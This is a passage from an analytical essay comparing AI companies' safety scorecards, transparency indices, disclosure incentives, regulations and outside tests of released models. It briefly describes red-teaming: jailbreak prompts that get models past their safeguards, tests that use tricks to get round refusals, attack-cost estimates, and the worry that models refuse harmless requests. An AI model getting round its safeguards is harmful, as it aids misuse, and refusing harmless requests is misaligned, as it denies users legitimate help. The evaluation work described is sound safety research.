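| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
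| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Only five of the nine labs are in the table. Mistral and Z.ai promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not done so when SaferAI did the scoring. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise and had published no frameworks. SaferAI also scored seven companies outside the group of nine, ranging from G42, an Emirati technology group, at 24% to the Canadian company Cohere at 8%. Microsoft and Amazon both scored 18%.

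The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a standard from industries that have had decades to practise. The last row is a better guide to what is feasible. A company that copied the best provision adopted by any of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Governance has the most room for improvement, since combining the best existing provisions would score 75% and the typical company scores 20%.

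Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. OpenAI leads on the average of the other three dimensions, 33% to 29%. Anthropic is the only company whose framework describes something like an executive risk officer. It scored 75% for this in the July 2025 sheet, which adds about 0.6 points to its overall score under the weights given there. If the same figures held in December, this one post accounts for more than half of Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI. The post may well be valuable, but a one-point gap is too small to support a theory about Amodei's and Altman's beliefs.

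Amazon scores highest for describing how it secures its models, at 74%. Anthropic and OpenAI each score 40%, and xAI, which said only that its security standards were "appropriate", scores zero. Amazon provides nearly three pages of details, such as which encryption standards it uses. It also sells cloud computing to customers who want such details, so the most likely explanation for its score is its business rather than fear of AI.

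As in the Index, the companies score lowest on loss of human control, the danger that leaders who are frightened of AI talk about most. SaferAI looked for measures that would give positive evidence that a model will not escape human control. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Most companies describe research they hope to do in this area.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI share the top score of 50% for pause pledges, which are commitments to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated level of danger without adequate safeguards. No other company scored more than 25%. All four hedge their pledges. xAI, for example, says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it considers the risks unjustifiable. Anthropic also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival already has an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, since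 its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI has a similar clause. A leader who is very afraid of catastrophe, and just as afraid of losing the race, could sign such a policy in good faith.

Cohere's framework is the clearest example of doubts about a danger shaping a policy. It leaves out the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, saying that the studies behind this worry lack "methodological maturity and transparency". The claim under test predicts this sort of link between belief and policy, but a company that simply wanted to avoid the work could give the same reason. SaferAI gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying what it excludes, even though Cohere had given a reason. SaferAI may have found that reason weak, but its criteria also assume that these risks are worth covering, so a sceptic's policy will tend to score badly however carefully the sceptic has thought about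 it.

SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest. It helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third of the twelve, with a score of 90% for the security levels it sets. G42 is not among the nine labs, so this does not distort the comparison between them. But it suggests that a company can raise its score by taking advice from people who know the criteria, even if it changes nothing except the document.

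### Google DeepMind and Meta change places

Google DeepMind and Meta are a useful pair for testing whether beliefs matter, because both belong to rich internet companies but Hassabis has expressed far more worry in public than Zuckerberg. SaferAI rates Meta slightly higher. The Index rates Google DeepMind much higher, and the gap is even larger on AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by Zach Stein-Perlman that scores companies on how they deal with extreme risks.

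| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Sustainability ratings of companies also disagree, and Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) divided the disagreement into three parts. Raters may look at different things (scope), score the same thing differently (measurement), or disagree about how much each thing matters (weights).

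AI Lab Watch and SaferAI disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta mostly because they score different things. Two of AI Lab Watch's seven categories account for 70% of Google DeepMind's 16-point lead over Meta. Google DeepMind scores 29% to Meta's 1% on risk assessment, which makes up 27% of the total score, and 56% to 28% on boosting safety research, which makes up 14%. After weighting, these gaps are worth 7.6 and 3.9 points. SaferAI gives no credit for tests a lab has already run or papers it has already published. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said in July 2025 that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies.

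Scores depend heavily on which documents the rater reads, as SaferAI's own ratings show. For its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI read every public document it could find, including research papers and reports on individual models, and Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta. By July 2025, SaferAI was reading only frameworks, and Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) treated the two rounds as the same analysis, which would suggest that Google DeepMind's practices had worsened sharply. Part of the change may be real, since companies had published new frameworks in the meantime, but SaferAI had also stopped counting the kind of document in which Google DeepMind does best.

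SaferAI had sensible reasons for the switch. A research paper from 2022 may describe something the lab tried once and dropped, whereas a framework is a standing commitment. Large companies also publish more, so counting papers would favor them. But researchers can't compare the 2024 scores with later ones to track a lab over time.

Differences in measurement explain less of the disagreement. The Index's Safety Frameworks domain draws on SaferAI's criteria and on evidence SaferAI supplied. Although the scope is nearly the same, the Index's reviewers still graded Google DeepMind (C) one step above Meta (C-). They may have been more forgiving of Google DeepMind's vague wording than SaferAI was, perhaps because they had just read about the company's research. Meta explains how a catastrophe might happen and how it will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind relies on phrases such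 as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI penalises. The reviewers also graded in June 2026, after both companies had revised their frameworks, so some of the difference may come from changes in the documents.

The two sets of graders hardly disagree, since both results suggest that the two policies are about equally weak. The Index's letter grades are one step apart, the smallest gap they can show, and SaferAI's scores differ by less than one point in 100. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one of them from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 points, so two such changes would erase Meta's lead.

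SaferAI's weights decide whether Google DeepMind or Meta ranks higher only because their scores are so close. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on risk treatment and lower on the other three dimensions. If SaferAI had given risk treatment a third of the total instead of a quarter, and split the rest equally, Google DeepMind would have ranked slightly ahead. On AI Lab Watch, the weights hardly matter for these two companies. Weighting all seven categories equally would give Google DeepMind about 20% and Meta about 4%.

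A researcher comparing how careful Hassabis's and Zuckerberg's labs are will get a different answer depending on whether "careful" means testing models and doing safety research, or making firm promises. Better scoring won't remove this difference, so the researcher has to decide which kind of carefulness a leader's fear should affect.

### How much the scorecards agree

Spearman's rank correlation is the usual way to compare two rankings. For *n* companies, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a company's positions in the two rankings and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For the five companies they share, SaferAI's ranking and the Summer 2026 Index differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which are one place apart. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation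 is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

The correlation of 0.9 gives only limited support to both scorecards because it covers just five companies. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings agree with the Index at least this well, so a random ordering would do as well about one time in 24. The correlation also depends on which edition of the Index is used and which domains are included. The Winter 2025 edition is closer in date to the policies SaferAI read, and it placed xAI narrowly ahead of Meta, which lowers the correlation to 0.7. A random ordering would do at least that well about one time in nine. Removing the Information Sharing domain from that edition puts Meta back above xAI and returns the correlation to 0.9.

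AI Lab Watch's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's and 0.9 with the Summer 2026 Index's. Anthropic ranks first on all of these scorecards, and xAI ranks last or second to last of the five labs on each. The scorecards differ mainly on the labs in the middle.

A researcher could cover nine companies by giving zero to the four labs that have published no framework. The correlation with the Summer 2026 Index would then be about 0.85, but much of it would arise because the Index's reviewers also mark those labs down for not publishing one.

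The raters are also not independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) arranged its November 2025 evidence on safety frameworks under SaferAI's headings and used the same version of Anthropic's policy as SaferAI. The July 2025 sheet also printed percentage scores for each criterion in SaferAI's format. The Index starts its own record of safety research from AI Lab Watch's. If SaferAI misread a clause in Meta's framework, the mistake could appear in both scorecards, and readers could take the agreement as confirmation.

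The Index's agreement with SaferAI does not depend on the Safety Frameworks domain, for which the Index borrowed SaferAI's work. Subtracting that domain from the Summer 2026 scores, in the same way as with Information Sharing, leaves Anthropic between 2.59 and 2.65, OpenAI between 2.20 and 2.28, Google DeepMind between 1.95 and 2.01, Meta between 1.18 and 1.24, and xAI between 0.52 and 0.58. The order is unchanged, so the correlation with SaferAI is still 0.9.

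The ranks are easier to defend than the percentages. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the current version of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. SaferAI does have a written scale, but its researchers admit that the line between a criterion "partially addressed" (25%) and one "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. Google DeepMind's similar scores on the two scorecards, 20% and 21%, are a coincidence.

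More raters would help if they gathered their own evidence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that UC Berkeley researchers assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 and found that the four followed high-priority practices for general-purpose AI to varying degrees. The practices are probably those in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which also comes from Berkeley. eWeek reports no scores or ranking, so we can't use the assessment to break the tie between Google DeepMind and Meta.

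## What companies choose to disclose

New raters, like existing ones, would get most of their evidence about a lab's safety conduct from the lab itself. A lab's score therefore depends partly on what it does and partly on how much it publishes.

### The careful lab that scores badly

A hypothetical scorecard lists ten precautions that a good lab would take and gives one point for each precaution the graders can find evidence of. Lab A takes eight of them but publishes evidence of only three, so it scores 3. Lab B takes four and documents them all. It has also published a policy promising two more, but its staff ignore the policy. The graders have to take company documents at face value, so Lab B scores 6 and ranks well ahead of Lab A, even though Lab A takes twice as many precautions.

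More generally, suppose a lab takes a share *c* of the precautions, discloses a share *d* of those it takes, and falsely claims a share *f* of those it doesn't take. Its score, as a share of the maximum, is *cd* + (1 − *c*)*f*. This is 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.3 for Lab A and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6 for Lab B. Taking one more precaution raises the score by an average of *d* − *f* points, so a lab that discloses little also gains less from becoming more careful. The gain is 3/8 of a point for Lab A and 2/3 for Lab B.

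Now suppose Lab A's board hires a chief executive who believes the public deserves to be warned and who orders the staff to publish everything. The lab's score rises from 3 to 8, although its precautions haven't changed. A researcher comparing the two scores would conclude that a worried leader had improved the lab's conduct.

Fear could also make a leader publish less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how open they are about their models, and some companies gave reasons for withholding information. Google, for example, said that revealing how much computing power it used in training could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods. This may be an excuse for protecting trade secrets, but a leader who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous could give the same reason. Disclosure bias can therefore make worried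 leaders' labs look better or worse than they are, and researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from those labs' scores.

The Future of Life Institute can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, so its staff chose indicators for which they could find meaningful differences between companies. They left out how much labs invest in protecting their models from theft because labs rarely publish this, which means a lab that spent heavily on security without disclosing it would get no credit.

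SaferAI admits that it may underrate labs that disclose little and overrate labs that disclose a lot. xAI is an example of the second problem. It promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card, where labs usually report those results. Stelling and colleagues defend their own approach by saying that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. That is a good reason to give a low grade to a company that discloses nothing, but the grade then partly measures whether the company reports its practices publicly.

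### Should graders assume the worst?

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) give a reason to treat silence as bad news. Milgrom describes a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume any missing fact is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

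Suppose that labs' safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each lab knows its own level and can prove it. If they all stay silent, outsiders rate every lab at the average, 50, so labs above 50 gain by disclosing. Outsiders then lower their estimate of the silent labs to 25, so labs between 25 and 50 disclose too. The estimate falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it happened among AI labs, an F would be a fair estimate of the conduct of a lab that publishes nothing.

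*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that unravelling stops early if disclosing hurts the company that does it. Suppose a lab loses the equivalent of 20 points by disclosing, perhaps because rivals learn from what it publishes. A lab that scores 40 then ends up with 20 if it discloses. If all the labs below 40 stay silent, outsiders rate them at their average, which is also 20, so only labs above 40 disclose. A silent lab could score anywhere below 40, and outsiders who assumed the worst would be badly wrong about most of the silent labs.

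Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that unravelling also fails if outsiders can't tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but one lab in four has no evidence about its own safety, and outsiders don't know which labs these are. A lab with evidence will now disclose it only if its safety level is above 33. Labs below 33 stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from labs with no evidence. Half of the silent labs have no evidence and average 50, while the other half are hiding bad news and average about 17. Outsiders therefore rate a silent lab at 33, the average of the two groups, so a lab gains from disclosing only if its level is higher than that.

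Publishing can give away an AI lab's trade secrets, and Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks may invite lawsuits. Disclosure can also lower a lab's score. OpenAI was the only one of the nine labs to tell the Future of Life Institute when outside testing took place relative to internal use of a model. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute's Index lists this as a weakness and recommends that OpenAI assess risks earlier. Other labs may do the same or worse, but they avoided the criticism by not describing what they do.

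Outsiders also can't usually tell whether a lab ran a dangerous-capability test and disliked the result or never ran it. Dye's model fits this case imperfectly, because its uninformed firms have done nothing wrong, while a lab that never ran the test has been careless. Silence about an important test is therefore some evidence of poor conduct, even if it reveals little about how dangerous the lab's AI model is. The Index's reviewers disagreed about a similar question when they graded labs with no whistleblowing policy and no reported incidents, and the theory doesn't clearly favour either side.

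Unravelling also requires an audience that rewards companies for disclosing good news. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling AI mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice the transparency score of companies that also serve consumers. They suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risk and so ask more questions. A lab with mostly casual users has less to gain from proving that it is careful, whatever its leader believes.

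### What polluters disclose

To find out whether openness goes with good conduct, researchers need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from voluntary disclosures. AI has no such measure yet, though embedded evaluators, who get access similar to an employee's inside a lab, may help supply one. Pollution researchers have one because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government.

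Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure*, studied 191 firms in the five most polluting American industries: paper, chemicals, oil and gas, metals and mining, and utilities. They scored each firm's voluntary environmental disclosures and compared the scores with its record on toxic waste. The cleaner firms disclosed more. The scoring gave most weight to hard facts that a dirty firm would struggle to imitate, so the result provides less support for a scorecard that rewards promises.

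*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) studies firms that disclose many of their environmental impacts but leave out the most damaging ones. It uses data on 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. For each firm, it compares the share of impacts disclosed with the same share weighted by how much damage each impact did. A firm that reported eight of its ten impacts would have a gap of 60 points if those eight caused only 20% of its damage. The most damaging firms were less likely than others to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny.

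If labs behave like these firms, public scores contain some information about conduct and should be most trustworthy for the labs that journalists and campaigners watch closely, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But a tendency across hundreds of firms can have many exceptions, and with nine labs, a couple could reverse a result. AI labs also have no equivalent of the emissions register, so a lab that leaves out its worst news is less likely to be exposed.

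There are signs of selective disclosure in AI. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, 12 published tests of what their main model could do, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results at release. Of those four, only Anthropic and OpenAI are among the nine labs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern in benchmarks. Almost all the leading developers report capability results, but few report much on safety or fairness.

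### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Transparency Index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it discloses enough about. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), set out to measure "comprehensive transparency" about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, so the indicators cover many topics besides safety, including training data, water use and the number of users. The latest edition came out in December 2025.

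| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Z.ai, the ninth lab, did not reply to the researchers' invitation in 2025. The averages include companies outside the nine, such as IBM, which scored 95 in the latest edition.

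Stanford HAI concludes from the fall in average scores, from 58 to 41, that AI companies became less transparent in 2025. This is probably true, but the scores exaggerate the change. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower marks, and some of them clearly disclosed less. For example, OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report.

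The researchers attribute much of the early rise, from 37 to 58, to a change in method. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

The 2025 edition comes close to isolating the effect of disclosure on scores. The researchers sent each company its initial scores and invited it to respond. By the end of this process, the average score had risen by 9.71 points, about a quarter of the final average. A few of the changes came from the researchers applying their standards more consistently, but the vast majority followed from what companies told them. Nothing suggests that the companies changed how they built their models in those weeks.

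Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and companies whose reports the researchers had to write averaged 25. This gap exists partly because secretive companies are less willing to take part. The two groups were closer, at 4.6 and 3.5 points, on six indicators that depend on things a company must already have made public, such as its terms of use. The gap is also smaller among the eight labs in the table. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports and average 36, while the other five average 27. Anthropic scored highest of the eight without writing its own report, although it responded to its first scores.

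According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

A scorecard can change the record it measures, as happened with companies' disclosures about security against theft. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models, but at the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did it. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they studied disclosed their measures, partly because the researchers had asked. Some of those eight may have improved their security in the meantime, and others may have had good security all along.

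None of this supports using a company's openness as a sign that its leader fears extinction. In 2023 Meta had the highest score of the six companies that appear in all three editions, and Anthropic came fourth. By 2025 Meta was last and Anthropic second. Meta used to publish a lot about its models because it gave them away for others to build on, a business strategy that had little to do with fear of extinction.

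Labs that are more open also tend to get higher safety grades. For the eight labs in the table, the rank correlation between the latest transparency scores and the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index is 0.79. Two unrelated rankings would agree that well less than one time in 40. Removing the Index's Information Sharing domain leaves these eight labs in the same order, so the correlation stays at 0.79. Careful labs may be more open, as the companies that polluted less were. But the Index's graders may also be rewarding openness in the other five domains, where they rely on what companies publish. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

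### Who answers the survey

The Future of Life Institute surveys labs about matters they rarely make public, such as whistleblowing rules, outside testing and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey in 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before.

All five labs that answered the survey have higher overall scores than all four that didn't. If answering had nothing to do with scores, a split this clean would happen one time in 126, though it depends on Z.ai finishing 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. The five average 1.83 and the other four 0.58. Answering raises a lab's score slightly because it is one of the Index's indicators. It also lets labs tell reviewers about good practices they haven't published. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their whistleblowing policies, but Meta, for example,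 described its own in the survey. A lab with little to report may also see no point in answering.

This makes xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 harder to interpret. Survey answers count toward scores in several domains, so a lab that stops answering can lose marks in several at once without acting any less safely. Reviewers also criticized the tests xAI did publish, which included no data on how well its models could carry out AI research. xAI's conduct may well have got worse, but the score can't show by how much.

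A researcher using the survey should record a missing answer as unknown rather than as a no. Four missing answers to a yes-or-no question can be filled in only 16 ways, so the researcher can easily check whether a link between leaders' beliefs and labs' answers holds in all of them. Many links would not, because the four labs that didn't answer include those of Musk, who has feared AI for over a decade, and Mensch, the clearest sceptic.

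### What the law forces into the open

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes the role outside evaluators played. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks, which brings labs closer to Milgrom's salesman, who can conceal facts but can't misreport them. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Companies may still black out trade secrets and security details, and they must report safety incidents to the state but don't have to tell the public.

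New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the Californian law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026. Companies can meet these duties by signing a Code of Practice, which requires those with the riskiest models to send a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. But Wan and colleagues say the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers, though they must publish a summary of their training data.

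Mistral signed the Code, but the Index gives it an F for safety frameworks because it has published none. If one of its models is powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules, the AI Office may have a framework that no grader has seen. Signing is also a poor guide to leaders' beliefs, since Mensch's Mistral signed the whole Code and Musk's xAI signed only part of it.

Laws that require disclosure reduce the bias that made Lab B look better than Lab A. If a law made both labs publish a full and truthful account of their precautions, Lab A would score 8 and Lab B would score 4. Existing laws cover only some precautions and some companies. Where they apply to one lab and not another, the difference in what the two publish may be due entirely to the law rather than to their leaders.

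But these laws also remove some of the evidence about what leaders would do without legal requirements. In 2024, publishing a safety framework was voluntary, so it gave a hint of a company's priorities. A large lab that publishes one now may only be obeying Californian law. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's Code specifically names. SaferAI gives credit for covering it, but that credit may partly reflect the EU's rules rather than Hassabis's priorities.

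Researchers can still look at what a lab publishes beyond what the law requires. This is unusually easy with Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI rated the older policy because it was more comprehensive, and the parts that appear only in that policy are a better guide to what Anthropic chose to promise. For a lab with a single framework, a researcher would have to go through it clause by clause and set aside what the law requires.

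## Records of what labs did

A safety framework is a lab's own account of what it intends to do, even when the law requires one. Outsiders can learn more about what the lab does by checking whether it kept its promises, finding out what it spends on safety, testing the models it sells, or sending people inside to look.

### Promises kept and broken

In 2023 the White House got 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing new models for dangers and watermarking AI-made images. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the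 whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The other five of the nine labs had not made the commitments. The average across all 16 companies was 53%, and Apple had the lowest score, 13%.

The three labs with worried leaders scored better than Meta, as the claim under test predicts. But if the four labs were ranked at random, Meta would come last one time in four. The differences between labs are also small given how much the scoring depends on judgement. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, and only five indicators separate OpenAI from Meta.

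Company size or membership in an industry association could also explain the highest scores. The six highest scorers, which include Microsoft and Amazon, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes technical reports partly to help its members keep commitments like these. Most of its members are also very large companies, which can afford staff to write everything up.

Like the scorecards, the audit lets companies control their own scores, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought this was fairer to the companies. As a result, some of the 11 companies that published nothing about guarding their models against theft may have guarded them as promised and still scored zero.

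A company could also get a point too easily. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there. The AI Safety Index's reviewers, who could use court records, marked Meta down over children's safety.

The most convincing points involve somebody outside the company, because that makes them harder for the company to exaggerate. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that let it test their models directly.

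The frameworks promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are simpler to audit, since a company either published one or didn't. Seven of the nine labs promised to publish one by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has a list of published frameworks that includes those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai missed the deadline, and Mistral still had not published a framework in the summer of 2026.

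This is weak evidence about beliefs. Mistral's chief executive is a sceptic, but Z.ai's chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published their frameworks before the summit, so keeping the promise took them almost no extra work. Only Meta and xAI had to write a new document to keep it.

xAI then broke its framework's promise to share safety test results by releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, which it published only in August. A lapse like this is good evidence in one respect: the release had a date, anyone could see that the document was missing, and nothing xAI wrote later could change that. Musk's fear of AI evidently did not prevent it, though the claim under test is only that a less fearful owner would have done worse.

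The missing card does not show that xAI skipped the tests. Google also released a model before its card was out, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and published the card about three weeks later. Comparing labs by their lapses would require checking every lab's releases, including those that journalists ignored. It would also require deciding how to treat labs that promise very little. DeepSeek and Alibaba could not break the Seoul promise because they never made it, but that does not make them more careful than Z.ai.

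### Staff, computing power and papers

Spending on safety is more convincing than a promise because a lab that assigns a tenth of its researchers to safety gives up the other work they would have done.

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which would spend four years working out how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share. The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because the amount was fixed in 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been only 1.25% of the total four years later.

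The nine labs have published no comparable figures for safety staff or safety computing in 2025 or 2026. One reason is commercial sensitivity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly for this reason.

It is also unclear what counts as safety. A lab with 1,000 researchers might have 50 who study how to keep control of very capable models and 150 who train the current model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The second group's work makes the model both safer and easier to sell, so the lab could honestly say that either 5% or 20% of its researchers work on safety. If labs had to report this figure, those whose leaders like to talk about safety might simply use the broader definition.

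The labs have these figures internally, and at least one outside group has seen some of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on headcount and training compute in the autumn of 2026. They were studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the same access could be used to measure what share of that research concerns safety, and reporting a percentage would reveal less than reporting the underlying numbers.

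For now, researchers have to use what labs publish. Wang and colleagues checked whether companies named a trust and safety team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller company outside the nine, met that standard. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest overall scores, did not.

The other available measure is the number of published papers. In the Future of Life Institute's count of work relevant to extreme risks, Anthropic is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, and xAI is one of four labs with none. The gaps at the bottom are large enough to be informative, and xAI's lack of papers is hard to reconcile with Musk's fears. The gaps at the top are less informative, because a lab with an academic culture will publish work that another lab keeps to itself, and a minor paper counts as much as a major one. The count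 also isn't adjusted for lab size. Google DeepMind had many more researchers than Anthropic for most of that period, so its papers were probably a smaller part of its work.

### Tests of released models

Outsiders can test a model that is already on sale without the company's cooperation. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index, which is unrelated to the Future of Life Institute's report card, measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The overall score is a weighted mean of the two rates that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

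The score draws on five tests. Four are based on public benchmarks, and in the fifth, Artificial Analysis uses common tricks to get round a model's refusals. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias and manipulation because how a model should respond to them is a matter of judgement. A chief executive who worries about extinction and one who doesn't would presumably both want their model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, so the score does not favour either one's view of which risks are real.

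Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the companies' own services, but it runs downloadable models itself, without the separate safety filters that a company might add, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. Two labs could therefore train equally cautious models and get different scores because one of them lets people download its model. Meta gave its models away for business reasons, and several other labs may have done the same, though the difference in scores is arguably fair because giving away a model that people can misuse is also a choice about safety.

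A larger problem is that a good safety score may reflect a capable model rather than a careful company. More capable models are better at detecting a weapons request disguised as a chemistry lesson, and at recognising an innocent question that mentions poison. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single score for general capability and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Results on many of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, so a company could present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

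Later tests suggest that more capable models are not always safer. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks when it came out in late 2025, but trailed other leading models on safety. Stanford HAI also cites research in which making a model safer made it less accurate. Where there is such a trade-off, a good safety result is better evidence that a company cares about safety, because the company gave up some performance to get it.

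In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted jailbreaks well. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Both companies sold reasoning models and simpler ones, so a researcher who compared one company's reasoning model with the other's simpler model could mistake the effect of the model type for a difference in how much care the companies took.

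The sensible comparison is between models of similar capability. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, came close to this in July 2026, when it tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

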